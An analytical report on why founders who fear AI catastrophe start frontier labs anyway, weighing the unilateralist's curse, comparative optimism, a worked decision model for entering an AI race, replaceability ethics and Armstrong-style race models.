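# Safety-motivated AI founders and the belief that their own lab is safer than its rivals

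## The optimist-selection argument and the founders who do not seem to fit it

People who think advanced AI could cause human extinction founded several of the companies that now build it. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015. Dario Amodei left OpenAI with colleagues and set up Anthropic in 2021, and Musk launched xAI in 2023. All four are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) observed that the labs have spent years warning that their technology could become extremely dangerous while the business of building it grew.

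Given this history, the founders of the frontier labs look like counterexamples to a familiar argument about who builds risky technology. The argument is that people differ in how dangerous they think a technology is, and the worried ones stay away, leaving the work to those who most underestimate the danger. Either the argument fails for AI, or the founders are optimists in a narrower sense: they think AI is dangerous in general but less dangerous if they build it themselves. If the second is true, it matters whether this belief speeds up AI development as much as general optimism would.

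### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the formal version of the argument. In one of its examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and sprays, and the temperature falls for everybody. One dissenting judgment decides the outcome for all twenty, a tendency the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

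Their model has *N* actors who can each take the same step alone. The step has a true value *V*\* for the common good, which nobody knows. Each actor's estimate is *V*\* plus a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each actor goes ahead if the estimate comes out above zero. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, so that *V*\* is negative, and let *p* be the chance that any one actor wrongly judges it beneficial. Then the chance that at least one of them takes it is

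P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If five actors each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly approving, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%. There is therefore a 41% chance that at least one approves, even though each was 90% likely to get it right. That chance rises to 65% with ten actors and 88% with twenty.

The argument holds even if all the actors want what is best for everyone and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Pessimistic errors have no effect, because an actor who overestimates the harm just doesn't act, like the rest. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. As the group grows, the average of many independent estimates tends to become more accurate, but the outcome here depends on the highest estimate, which tends to move further above the truth.

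They propose that each actor allow for the curse by asking what the step is probably worth given that everyone else has looked at it and declined. In their worked case, on a scale where a typical error has size 1, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. A would-be founder who reasoned this way would count other capable people's decisions not to start a lab as evidence against starting one.

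The model describes a problem only when the step is harmful, since a good step needs just one actor willing to take it. The model also assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, concedes in a note that real actors usually share some of their information. If the five actors in the example all relied on the same evidence and made the same mistakes, they would act as one, and the chance of a wrong step would drop from 41% back to 10%. The founders of AI labs had read many of the same arguments and in several cases had worked together, so the true figure for any such group lies between the two.

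Another objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists people who did great good by acting against the consensus around them, including Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and concludes that a norm of conformity would mostly hold back progress. Bostrom and his co-authors had partly conceded this, writing that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history, though they suspected that people remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. The objection seems weak for AI, because the world would have recovered if Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, but the founders themselves warn of an outcome from which it would not recover.

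### Selection among AI developers

The argument applies to AI only if people disagree about the risk, and surveys show that they do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether states might agree to a moratorium, collects the results in a footnote. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. Of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so roughly half or more put the chance below 10%. If everyone who saw at least a 10% chance had refused to work on frontier models, there would still have been plenty of people to build them.

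*Optimist selection* is the tendency for the people who most underestimate a risky technology's dangers to be the ones who build it. It follows from the curse. However, the actors in the model judge the net value of a step, including its benefits, so someone who thinks the risk is high can still favour taking the step if they think the benefits are enormous. Selection therefore favours low estimates of risk but does not exclude high ones.

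Part of the industry fits the argument well. According to *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the chief executives of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia mostly dismiss or play down the risk of extinction. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind do not. Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post that predates OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. By the standard of the surveys, he is not one of the field's optimists, though the comparison is loose because the surveys ask about somewhat different events. He gave his figure after Anthropic was founded, so it is weaker evidence than Altman's post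 of what a founder believed beforehand.

### Absolute optimists after all?

*Absolute optimism* is the belief that the risk of catastrophe from building advanced AI is low, whoever builds it. An engineer who puts the chance at one in a thousand for any competent company is an absolute optimist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have argued for years that superintelligent AI would very probably kill everyone, think the founders belong in this group whatever they say. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people who really grasped the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did had found a way to convince themselves it would be fine. They compare a figure like Amodei's to the number a first-time contractor gives when he cannot deny that a project might go wrong but does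 not want to alarm the client. Bridge engineers, by their account, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and an engineer who sincerely expected a 10 to 25% chance of killing even one person would stop work. They infer that the founders do not believe their own numbers the way people believe in looking for traffic before crossing a street.

This saves the optimist-selection argument by distinguishing what people say from what they expect. It is somewhat plausible as psychology, and Yudkowsky and Soares report that they had talked to many of the founders beforehand. But it depends on their own estimate of the risk. A founder who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% is a great optimist if the true chance is near 100%, but a pessimist if it is 5%. The argument is also hard to test, because a founder's expressed alarm does not count against it.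 The forum article on Big Tech instead takes private conversations and old statements as signs that the founders' fears are sincere. It also notes that Altman and others have played the risk down more as their companies grew, so some founders may have become absolute optimists after founding their companies.

### Comparative optimism and inevitability

A founder can also sincerely believe the warning and still build advanced AI. *Comparative optimism* is the belief that the risk is lower if one's own lab builds advanced AI than if a rival does, however high both risks are. For example, a founder who expects a 20% chance of catastrophe if her lab builds it first, and 30% if a competitor does, is a comparative optimist.

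The terms *absolute* and *comparative* optimism come from psychology. Shepperd, Klein and colleagues (2013) separated the unrealistic forms of each in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism*, after finding that researchers had used one label for different things. In that literature, an absolute optimist is wrong by an objective standard, like someone who overestimates a lottery ticket's odds of winning. No such standard exists for AI catastrophe, so here both terms describe only what a person believes, not whether the belief is mistaken. In psychology, comparative optimists typically think misfortune is less likely to strike them than other people. An AI catastrophe would strike everybody, so the comparison here is between the labs that might cause it.

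Comparative optimism gives no reason to build if nobody else is going to, because the founder in the example would then be choosing between a 20% risk and no risk from this source. She also needs the *inevitability belief*, which is that others will build advanced AI whether or not one's own lab takes part. A researcher holds this belief if she thinks that, were her lab to close tomorrow, rivals would hire the staff and reach the same capability a few months later. A person can hold it with any estimate of the risk. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

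Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, says that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, yet describes building it as a "calculated bet". Anthropic's reasoning is that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than developers who care less about it.

A comparative optimist believes that the value of the step depends on who takes it, which contradicts an assumption of the original model by Bostrom and colleagues. Yet one of their own examples involves similar reasoning. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission might produce a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he thought German scientists were probably working on a bomb, so he took the idea to colleagues, which set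 off the British bomb project. He had never thought the weapon harmless, but he had changed his mind about what others would do without him. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat.

In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, a 2026 Bloomberg Opinion column, Parmy Olson asks why an explosive advance in AI would make everyone safer merely because it came from Anthropic first, and complains that under the company's logic "nothing could make it stop". As a point of logic, this is too strong. The company's argument assumes that advanced AI is inevitable and that Anthropic is safer than its rivals. An agreement binding every lab would remove the first premise, and evidence that Anthropic is no safer would remove the second. Her complaint has more force in practice, because both premises are hard to check from outside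 and the people best placed to check them have a stake in the answer.

### Motives apart from beliefs about risk

Part of the explanation may have little to do with estimates of risk, since building frontier AI also brings money, status and a role in important events. Olson points out that Anthropic is preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. In 2025 remarks reprinted in *If Anyone Builds It*, Musk said that AI was happening whether or not he took part, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant", and that he would rather take part. He believes AI is inevitable, but in those remarks he does not claim that his participation makes anyone safer.

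Fear of the catastrophe need not restrain such a person. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which disaster falls on all players alike, whoever causes it, and finds that the size of the disaster then does not affect each player's choice between waiting and deploying. The unilateralist's curse does not cover this case because it applies to actors who all seek the common good.

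The explanations can be true of the same founder at once, so they are easier to separate by looking at what founders do than by asking what they think. An absolute optimist has little reason to want the whole industry to slow down, whereas a comparative optimist who believes in inevitability should welcome a slowdown that binds everyone, while refusing to stop alone. Anthropic acted like the comparative optimist on 4 June 2026, when, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. This is evidence against plain absolute optimism at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about money or ambition, because a company risks little by asking for a pause that governments are unlikely to arrange.

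### What counts as acceleration

A lab founded on any of these beliefs might accelerate AI in two ways. It can bring forward the date when someone has a dangerous capability, such as a system that can develop more capable successors with little human help, and it can leave everyone less time for safety work before then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build AI that matches human ability in all areas, treats the loss of safety work as part of what racing means, because those who race put being first ahead of reducing the risk.

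The two effects often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A new competitor might leave the date of arrival unchanged and still frighten an established lab into cutting its final testing from six months to two. Another might bring the date forward by a year but publish safety research that would otherwise have taken three years. Each effect is the difference from what would have happened without the new lab. Rapid progress after a company's founding therefore proves little by itself about the company's effect, since the same progress might have come anyway, as a founder with the inevitability belief expects.

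## A model of the decision to found a lab

A founder who asks whether her lab would do good is comparing what would happen if she started it with what would happen if she didn't. This section illustrates that comparison with a simple model made for this report. The model covers only her effect on the risk of catastrophe, and its round numbers are assumed.

Parts of this model have precedents. Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, describes a similar idea in words in *Principles for the AGI Race*. By his definition, Alice is racing if she does something bad for everyone else on the grounds that it helps her beat Bob and that the world is better off if she wins. The forum essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* gives a formula for two competitors that weighs the safety one of them gives up against its better chance of winning. Both assume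 that the race has already begun. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is the closest published treatment of a safer newcomer. It finds that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments.

### If rivals will build it anyway

The model has five quantities:

- r_own is the risk of catastrophe if the founder's own lab builds advanced AI first.
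- r_rival is the risk if a rival builds it first.
- *w* is the chance that her lab comes first, given that she founds it.
- *d* is the *race cost*, the risk that one more competitor adds by leaving everyone less time for safety work.
- *q* is the chance that rivals build advanced AI even if she stays out.

The difference r_rival − r_own is the *safety gap*. A comparative optimist believes that it is positive.

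Suppose that *q* = 1, which is the inevitability belief in its pure form. If the founder stays out, a rival gets there first and the risk is r_rival. If she enters, the risk is

w × r_own + (1 − w) × r_rival + d

This is lower than r_rival whenever

w × (r_rival − r_own) > d

A founder who wants only to lower the total risk should enter if the safety gap, multiplied by her chance of winning, exceeds the risk her entry adds by intensifying the race. Suppose she estimates the risk at 30% if she wins and 40% if a rival does, and gives herself a one in four chance of winning. The safety gap then lowers the expected risk by 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points, so she should enter if the added risk from the race is below 2.5 points.

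The absolute level of risk cancels out, so she would make the same decision if she put the two risks at 3% and 13%, or at 80% and 90%. At 80% and 90%, she still founds the lab even though she expects AI to destroy civilisation either way. Governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

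The overall level of danger cancels out exactly only if the safety gap and the added risk from racing don't change with it. But a founder might believe that her lab would cut the risk by a quarter, whatever its level. Her safety gap would then be 10 percentage points if the rival's risk is 40%, and 20 points if it is 80%. If the added risk from racing is fixed, she has more reason to enter the more dangerous she thinks AI is. If it grows in proportion to the danger, the level of danger again doesn't affect whether she enters. A higher estimate of everyone's risk doesn't keep her out in any of these versions.

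### If rivals might not

Now suppose that *q* = 0, so nobody else will build advanced AI. The safety gap then no longer matters, and the founder's entry creates a risk of r_own where there was none. Only the benefits of AI could justify this. Let *b* be the largest risk she would accept for those benefits. She should enter if r_own is below *b*, but if she cares only about lowering risk, she should not enter.

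Most real founders would put *q* somewhere in between. If her lab would go ahead even when no rival did, she should enter when

q × (w × gap − d) > (1 − q) × (r_own − b)

The left side is the risk she removes in the futures where rivals build, and the right side is the net harm she does in the futures where she alone builds. Suppose the same founder's lab has a 30% risk and her rivals' labs a 40% risk, she has a one in four chance of winning, and racing adds 1 point of risk. Ignoring benefits, she removes 1.5 points of risk if rivals build and adds 30 if they don't. She must therefore be more than 95% sure that they will build for founding the lab to reduce expected risk. A founder with risks of 3% and 13% has the same safety gap but needs to be only 67% sure.

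The absolute risk therefore matters whenever inevitability is in doubt, and it matters most to the people who think AI is most dangerous. In this example, a founder who puts the risk at 30% and sees even a 10% chance that the world will hold back should not start a lab, unless she highly values the benefits. If she would accept a 20% risk for them, she needs to be only 87% certain that AI is inevitable, rather than 95%, to justify starting one.

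She could escape this result by stopping if she found that nobody else was building. Saunders therefore asks anyone in a race to write down in advance the conditions under which they would stop, and to have a workable plan for stopping. He thinks it is unrealistic for a lab to send everyone home, but the lab could stop making its models more capable and work on making existing ones reliable. Without such a plan, the founder has to include in her calculation the possibility that she was the only one building.

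### Selection on the safety gap

Founders act on imperfect estimates of the safety gap. Dividing the entry condition by *w* shows that a founder enters when she thinks the gap is larger than *d*/*w*. If the added racing lowers safety by 2.5 points (*d*) and she has a one in four chance of winning (*w*), the threshold is 10 points.

Suppose ten people could each start a lab that would be no safer than its rivals. Their independent estimates of the safety gap are normally distributed around the true value of zero, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each person has a 16% chance of making an estimate above the threshold for entering. The chance that all ten stay out is 0.841^10, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one enters is about 82%.

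On average, 1.6 of the ten candidates enter, and the entrants believe their labs are about 15 points safer than the rivals. Each entrant adds 2.5 points of risk and removes none. This is a form of the unilateralist's curse in which the candidates who enter tend to be those who overestimate how much safer their own lab would be, whatever they think of the overall danger. The result would be the same if all ten agreed that a rival's AI would carry a 40% risk. A founder's high estimate of the danger is therefore not evidence that her view of her own lab is free of this selection effect.

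A small but real safety advantage makes the problem worse. If each lab would actually be 5 points safer than its rivals, the chance that someone enters rises to more than 97%. Entry still does harm, because a lab with a one in four chance of winning reduces risk by only 1.25 points and adds 2.5. If founders instead all overestimated their own labs' safety by 5 points, the effect on entry would be the same, with no reduction in risk.

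As in the original model, it matters that the founders' errors are independent. If the errors all came from one mistaken belief about how reckless the existing labs were, the founders would all make the same decision, with an 84% chance that nobody entered and a 16% chance that all ten did.

The remedy that Bostrom and colleagues proposed also works less well for the decision to found a lab. In their model, each actor can treat the others' restraint as evidence because they are all judging the same step. A colleague who decides against starting a lab has judged mainly that her own lab would not be enough of an improvement. Her decision is some evidence about how dangerous the existing labs are, but little about anyone else's lab. A founder would learn more by asking informed outsiders, preferably people who will not own shares in her lab, to estimate how much safer it would be than its rivals.

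Founders' beliefs also have to be consistent with one another. Only one lab can be the safest, but several can be safer than whoever would otherwise win. If two labs each carry a risk of 20% and a third carries 50%, each of the first two is safer than the average of its rivals. Every lab can even be safer than its likely rivals at the moment of its founding, if each newcomer is safer than the labs already there. But this cannot stay true of all of them once they are competing, because a lab that was safer than its rivals when it started may be less safe than the next one founded. Founders' estimates of their chances of winning can also be inconsistent. Ten founders cannot each have a one in four chance, because the chances would add up to 250%.

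Each entry also changes the decision for the next person. Someone who doubted that advanced AI was coming has less reason to doubt it once another well-funded lab is trying to build it, so *q* rises. The founder above who needed to be 95% sure might have stayed out when only one company was trying, but entered after a second had joined. An absolute optimist could start this sequence, and comparative optimists could continue it without ever thinking the technology safe. Crowding partly offsets this, because a newcomer with many rivals has a smaller chance of winning and so needs a larger safety gap. However, a tenth lab probably adds less to the race than a second one did, which lowers the gap it needs.

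### Predictions that separate the two optimists

When a lab opens, both kinds of optimist hire researchers, buy computing power and train models. The harm from intensifying the race is the same whether the founder expects a catastrophe or dismisses the idea. Their behaviour should differ later, when circumstances change.

One such change is bad news about everyone's risk, for example evidence that a standard way of controlling AI systems fails as they become more capable. Comparative optimism can survive evidence of this kind that should refute absolute optimism. Suppose an absolute optimist puts the risk at 1% for any competent lab and would accept up to 5% for the benefits. If the evidence convinces her that the risk is 10%, she no longer has a reason to build. A comparative optimist might raise her estimates from 30% for her own lab and 40% for rivals to 50% and 60%. The gap is still 10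 points, so she goes on as long as she is sure that rivals will. If she thinks of her advantage as proportional, the new figures are 45% and 60%, and she should try harder to win because the gap has grown to 15 points.

A credible joint stop should have the opposite effect. If every rival would stop, and each could check on the others, *q* would fall close to zero and the safety gap would matter little. A comparative optimist should therefore accept the stop unless she thinks the benefits of AI are worth a 30% risk. The absolute optimist has less reason to accept it, since she would be giving up those benefits to avoid a risk of 1%.

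If a lab accepted a binding pause, that would be stronger evidence against absolute optimism than for comparative optimism. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms that care about profit, firms facing a high risk of disaster also prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), profit-maximising firms can, in some conditions, slow down together without a government forcing them to. A lab that joined a binding pause might therefore be run by people who believed they were the safest, or by people who wanted to stay in business.

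The third change, a rival becoming safer, bears most directly on comparative optimism. Suppose the rival's risk falls from 40% to 32% while the founder's stays at 30%. Her lab now reduces risk by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points, and if racing adds 1 point, she should slow down, merge with the rival or leave the field. An absolute optimist has no reason to react, because the gap was never her reason for building. In its Charter, OpenAI promises roughly this kind of response: it would stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and help it instead. Saunders, who saw almost no serious effort at OpenAI to find alternatives to racing, mentions the clause but says it seemed mostly unrealistic.

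This prediction is the hardest to test, because the founder judges for herself whether the rival has improved and stands to lose her company if she decides it has. A founder who kept finding new reasons why each improvement fell short would look the same to outsiders as one who was right. It is easier to check whether a lab has ever named something a rival could do that would make its own participation unnecessary. If it hasn't, its comparative optimism has no practical content.

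### Where the model is weak

The risk that a new lab adds by intensifying the race is hard to observe, but its existence is fairly well supported. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about late-stage development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting the same resources among more firms raises both total speed and the risk of doom once AGI arrives, and Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that each additional firm makes the race riskier. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests one way this might happen. Participants who had fallen behind in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often, so a newcomer that pulls ahead could make the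 labs behind it less careful.

None of this establishes the size of *d*, on which the decision depends. Suppose that a year of extra safety work would lower everyone's risk by 5 points. A race cost of 2.5 points then means advanced AI arrives six months sooner. The founder in the first example must therefore be confident that her company, through its hiring, publications and the investment it attracts, will speed up the whole field by less than six months. Saunders thinks that benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs cannot justify imposing a grave risk on others, but that benefits ten times as large perhaps could. By that standard, her race cost would have to be below 0.25 points, or about eighteen days of acceleration.

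Entry may not always be harmful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competition can push firms to deploy too early, but can also produce too little entry because firms wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. The paper's benchmark is the firms' joint profit, so entry that is too low by that standard might still be too high for everyone else.

The model also treats its quantities as independent, which makes founding a lab look better than it should. To have a good chance of coming first, a lab must raise money, scale up quickly and release products, all of which add to the race cost. The same pressure may lead it to shorten its own safety testing. r_own should therefore measure the risk from the founder's lab after years of competition, which could be much closer to r_rival than the risk from the lab she first planned. She can keep the race cost low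 by staying small and slow, but this gives up most of her chance of coming first. Saunders thinks that some Western labs would handle the technology more responsibly than others, but he calls the size of the difference uncertain and says it could change.

Founders may also overestimate *q*. Albert Einstein signed the letter that warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb, and he later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would fail to build one. Saunders calls this kind of mistake "racing your own shadow". He recommends checking how close the rival is, and points out that a competitor just behind the leader may have got there by copying. Such a competitor might not be able to overtake the leader, and it would slow down if the leader slowed down. In that case, the rival's progress that a lab cites as proof of inevitability is partly a result of the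 lab's own work.

A further assumption is that only the first lab matters. A lab that never comes first might still lower the risk by publishing safety research, by advising governments, or by setting standards that rivals feel pressed to copy, which is the aim of the strategy that Anthropic calls a race to the top. If this influence removes *s* points of risk, the condition becomes

w × gap + s > d

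and a lab with no chance of winning can still be worth founding. But influence is also available to people who do not build frontier models, such as independent researchers and auditors. So the founder should count only the influence that she could not have had without a frontier lab.

Coming second could also do harm. In the model, only the winner's AI affects the outcome. But if each lab's system could cause a catastrophe on its own, a safer lab adds its risk to the rival's instead of replacing it. With independent risks of 30% and 40%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%, compared with 40% without the safer lab. Comparative optimism then justifies entry only if the safer lab can use its AI or its influence to prevent catastrophes at other labs.

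*Pause from Behind*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, models two competitors who can each pause to reduce the risk that their AI takes over, and argues that under certain conditions the one who is behind should pause. The entry model supports this conclusion. As a lab falls behind, its chance of winning shrinks, so its participation removes less risk, but the pressure it puts on the leader may remain. A comparative optimist in a distant third place needs a very large safety gap or a lot of influence to justify continuing to race.

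### "If I don't, someone worse will"

The founder's reasoning is a version of an old moral argument. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observes that a contract killer could offer the same defence, and that most people would not take it seriously in that case. Smilansky (2012) considers this paper and a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* the two seminal discussions of the problem.

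The argument is most awkward for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialists condemn an act only if it makes a difference, so they seem unable to condemn an act that makes none, even when many such acts together do great harm.

Bernard Williams gave the argument a stronger form in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who is offered a job in a chemical weapons factory. George hates the idea, but he learns that the person who would take the job if he refused would pursue the work with far more zeal, so taking it seems to do positive good. In the entry model, *q* = 1 because the weapons will be made anyway, *w* = 1 because George fills an existing post and keeps the zealot out of it, and *d* = 0 because he adds no new competitor. The entry condition then requires only that the gap be greater than zero.

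A person who starts a new lab has a weaker case than George, because her rivals all remain when she enters. She displaces a rival only if she wins, but she adds to the race whether or not she does. The comparison with George fits an engineer who accepts an existing post at a frontier lab much better than it fits the lab's founder.

The founder also has to do good in a different way from George, who helps by working with less enthusiasm than his replacement would. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2014) gives Oskar Schindler as a real case of someone who did right inside a wicked enterprise. Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have, and used the money to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. The founder has to be better than her rivals at the dangerous work itself, because if she ran her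 lab inefficiently she would lose the race and, with it, her main reason for entering.

MacAskill's argument is about people who take lucrative but controversial jobs to give the money away. He holds that the harm done in such a job is no objection to taking it if the person does no more harm than their replacement would have and makes nobody worse off. His example is a petrochemical engineer whose company's emissions harm everyone a little. If she causes lower emissions than her replacement would have, everyone benefits. An AI catastrophe would also harm everyone, so a founder who lowered the total risk could likewise claim to benefit everyone. But the engineer can be fairly sure that someone else would take her job, whereas the founder has to estimate how the industry would have developed without her.

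80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, once used replaceability as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having presented too simple a view. An employer may find no suitable substitute, the top candidate is often much better than the next, and a displaced candidate goes on to do something else. Refusing a very harmful job still prevents great harm even if it averts only half of what the job would do. In AI, this means that *q* is rarely exactly 1, and that an unusually talented founding team is harder to replace than the average one. A founder who tells investors that nobody else could do what her team can do has little basis for claiming that someone else would have done it anyway.

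Glover replies that the scientist has left out the side effects of his choice. He could have done useful research instead, he makes weapons work more respectable among colleagues who look up to him, and by refusing he might have helped to discredit it. Glover pays particular attention to *spirals*, in which each person's act makes others more likely to act the same way. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Founding AI labs can work the same way, since each new lab raises *q* for the next candidate. A founder who treats *q* as independent of her own choice ignores this effect.

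One of Glover's examples bears on the race cost. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a plate of a hundred beans, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have scruples, so each takes one bean from every plate, reasoning that nobody can notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers still lose their entire lunch. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if that fraction is too small to detect. If ten labs each shorten the time for safety work by a few weeks, each lab's effect may be too small to measure, but together they may remove a large part of a year.

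Some objections do not depend on estimates. If others have held back from building AI because they thought it wrong, a founder profits from their restraint, which may be unfair. Glover gives unfairness little weight when nobody has to work harder because of it. The course notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) reply that unfairness is bad in itself, even if it burdens nobody. The objection applies only if people really are holding back, so it is weakest where the inevitability belief is true.

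Many people also think some acts are wrong even if someone else would have done them. 80,000 Hours points out that it is wrong to shoot a man just before a hired killer would have shot him, and MacAskill declines to defend careers such as contract killing whatever the replacement would do. On such views, the absolute level of risk matters, even though it cancelled out of the entry condition. Running a lab with a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe might be an ordinary business, but running one with a 30% chance of killing everyone looks more like contract killing, even if a competitor would run a 40% chance. Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high to accept for the first test of an atomic bomb.

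Glover calls this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, and may even rule it, but not through him. Glover admires people who live by it but doubts that they are always right, because others may suffer when they refuse to do wrong. He recalls Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives and is told that if he shoots one himself, the rest will go free. If Jim refuses on principle, nineteen people die who could have lived. But Jim can see the soldiers and their rifles and knows what will happen if he walks away, whereas no founder of an AI lab has been that sure of what the others would do.

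## Models of what an extra, safer competitor does to a race

In the entry model, the founder estimates how much harm a new lab does by intensifying the race. Race models instead derive that harm from the choices of labs that each decide how much safety to give up for speed and respond to one another. They can therefore show whether a newcomer that really is safer makes up for the pressure it puts on the other labs.

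### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that many later papers build on or criticise. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

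A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. At enmity 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at enmity 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

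s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives a safety level above 1, the teams choose total safety. With µ = 1 and enmity 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to 0%, 33% and 50%. Since enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, adding a third team to a race between two increases the risk as much as raising their enmity by half.

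A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, which makes every version of the race safer. In the version where each team knows only its own capability, a large µ also reverses the effect of an extra team. With enmity at 0.5, a third team that is no more careful than the others raises the risk from 56% to 63% at µ = 1, but lowers it from 4.7% to 3.1% at µ = 4. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

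### A newcomer that never cuts corners

Although the teams in this model all follow the same strategy, its rules also allow a newcomer that chooses total safety whatever the others do. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but it follows from their payoffs when gains and losses are weighed in the same way.

Two teams with µ = 1.5 and enmity 1, neither of which knows any team's capability, settle at a safety level of 0.75, so the risk is 25%. Adding the newcomer, whose capability is as uncertain as theirs, raises the total risk to 31%, because each original team cuts its safety to 0.64 when it has one more rival to beat. These cuts also reduce the newcomer's chance of winning from about 19% to 15%. If the original teams did not react, the total risk would fall to 20%.

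In the entry model's terms, the newcomer's safety removes about 5 points of risk, but its effect on the race adds more than 10. A third team that behaved like the first two would have raised the risk to 50%, so a perfectly safe newcomer increases the risk much less than an ordinary one, but still increases it.

This result depends on what the original teams think of the newcomer. The calculation assumed they would regard its success as no better than a disaster. The table shows what happens if they mind it less but still have an enmity of 1 towards each other.

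| Third team | Original teams' enmity towards it | Original teams' safety level | Third team's chance of winning | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.75 | – | 25% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| Totally safe | 1 | 0.64 | 15% | 31% |
| Totally safe | 0.5 | 0.78 | 21% | 18% |
| Totally safe | 0 | 1.00 | 33% | 0% |

The safe newcomer lowers the total risk if the other teams' enmity towards it is below about 0.76. A team that doesn't mind losing to the newcomer gains less by cutting corners to beat it. At enmity 0, each original team would rather see the newcomer succeed than win with an AI that might cause a disaster. To lower the risk, then, a new lab has to be safer than its rivals, and they have to be fairly content to see it win, which is hard to expect of companies competing for the same customers.

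### Distrust as a reason to cut corners

Enmity can come from commercial rivalry or national hostility, but also from comparative optimism. A founder may have nothing against a rival but see a 40% chance that the rival's apparently successful AI would later prove disastrous. She then values the rival's success at 0.6, so her enmity is 0.4.

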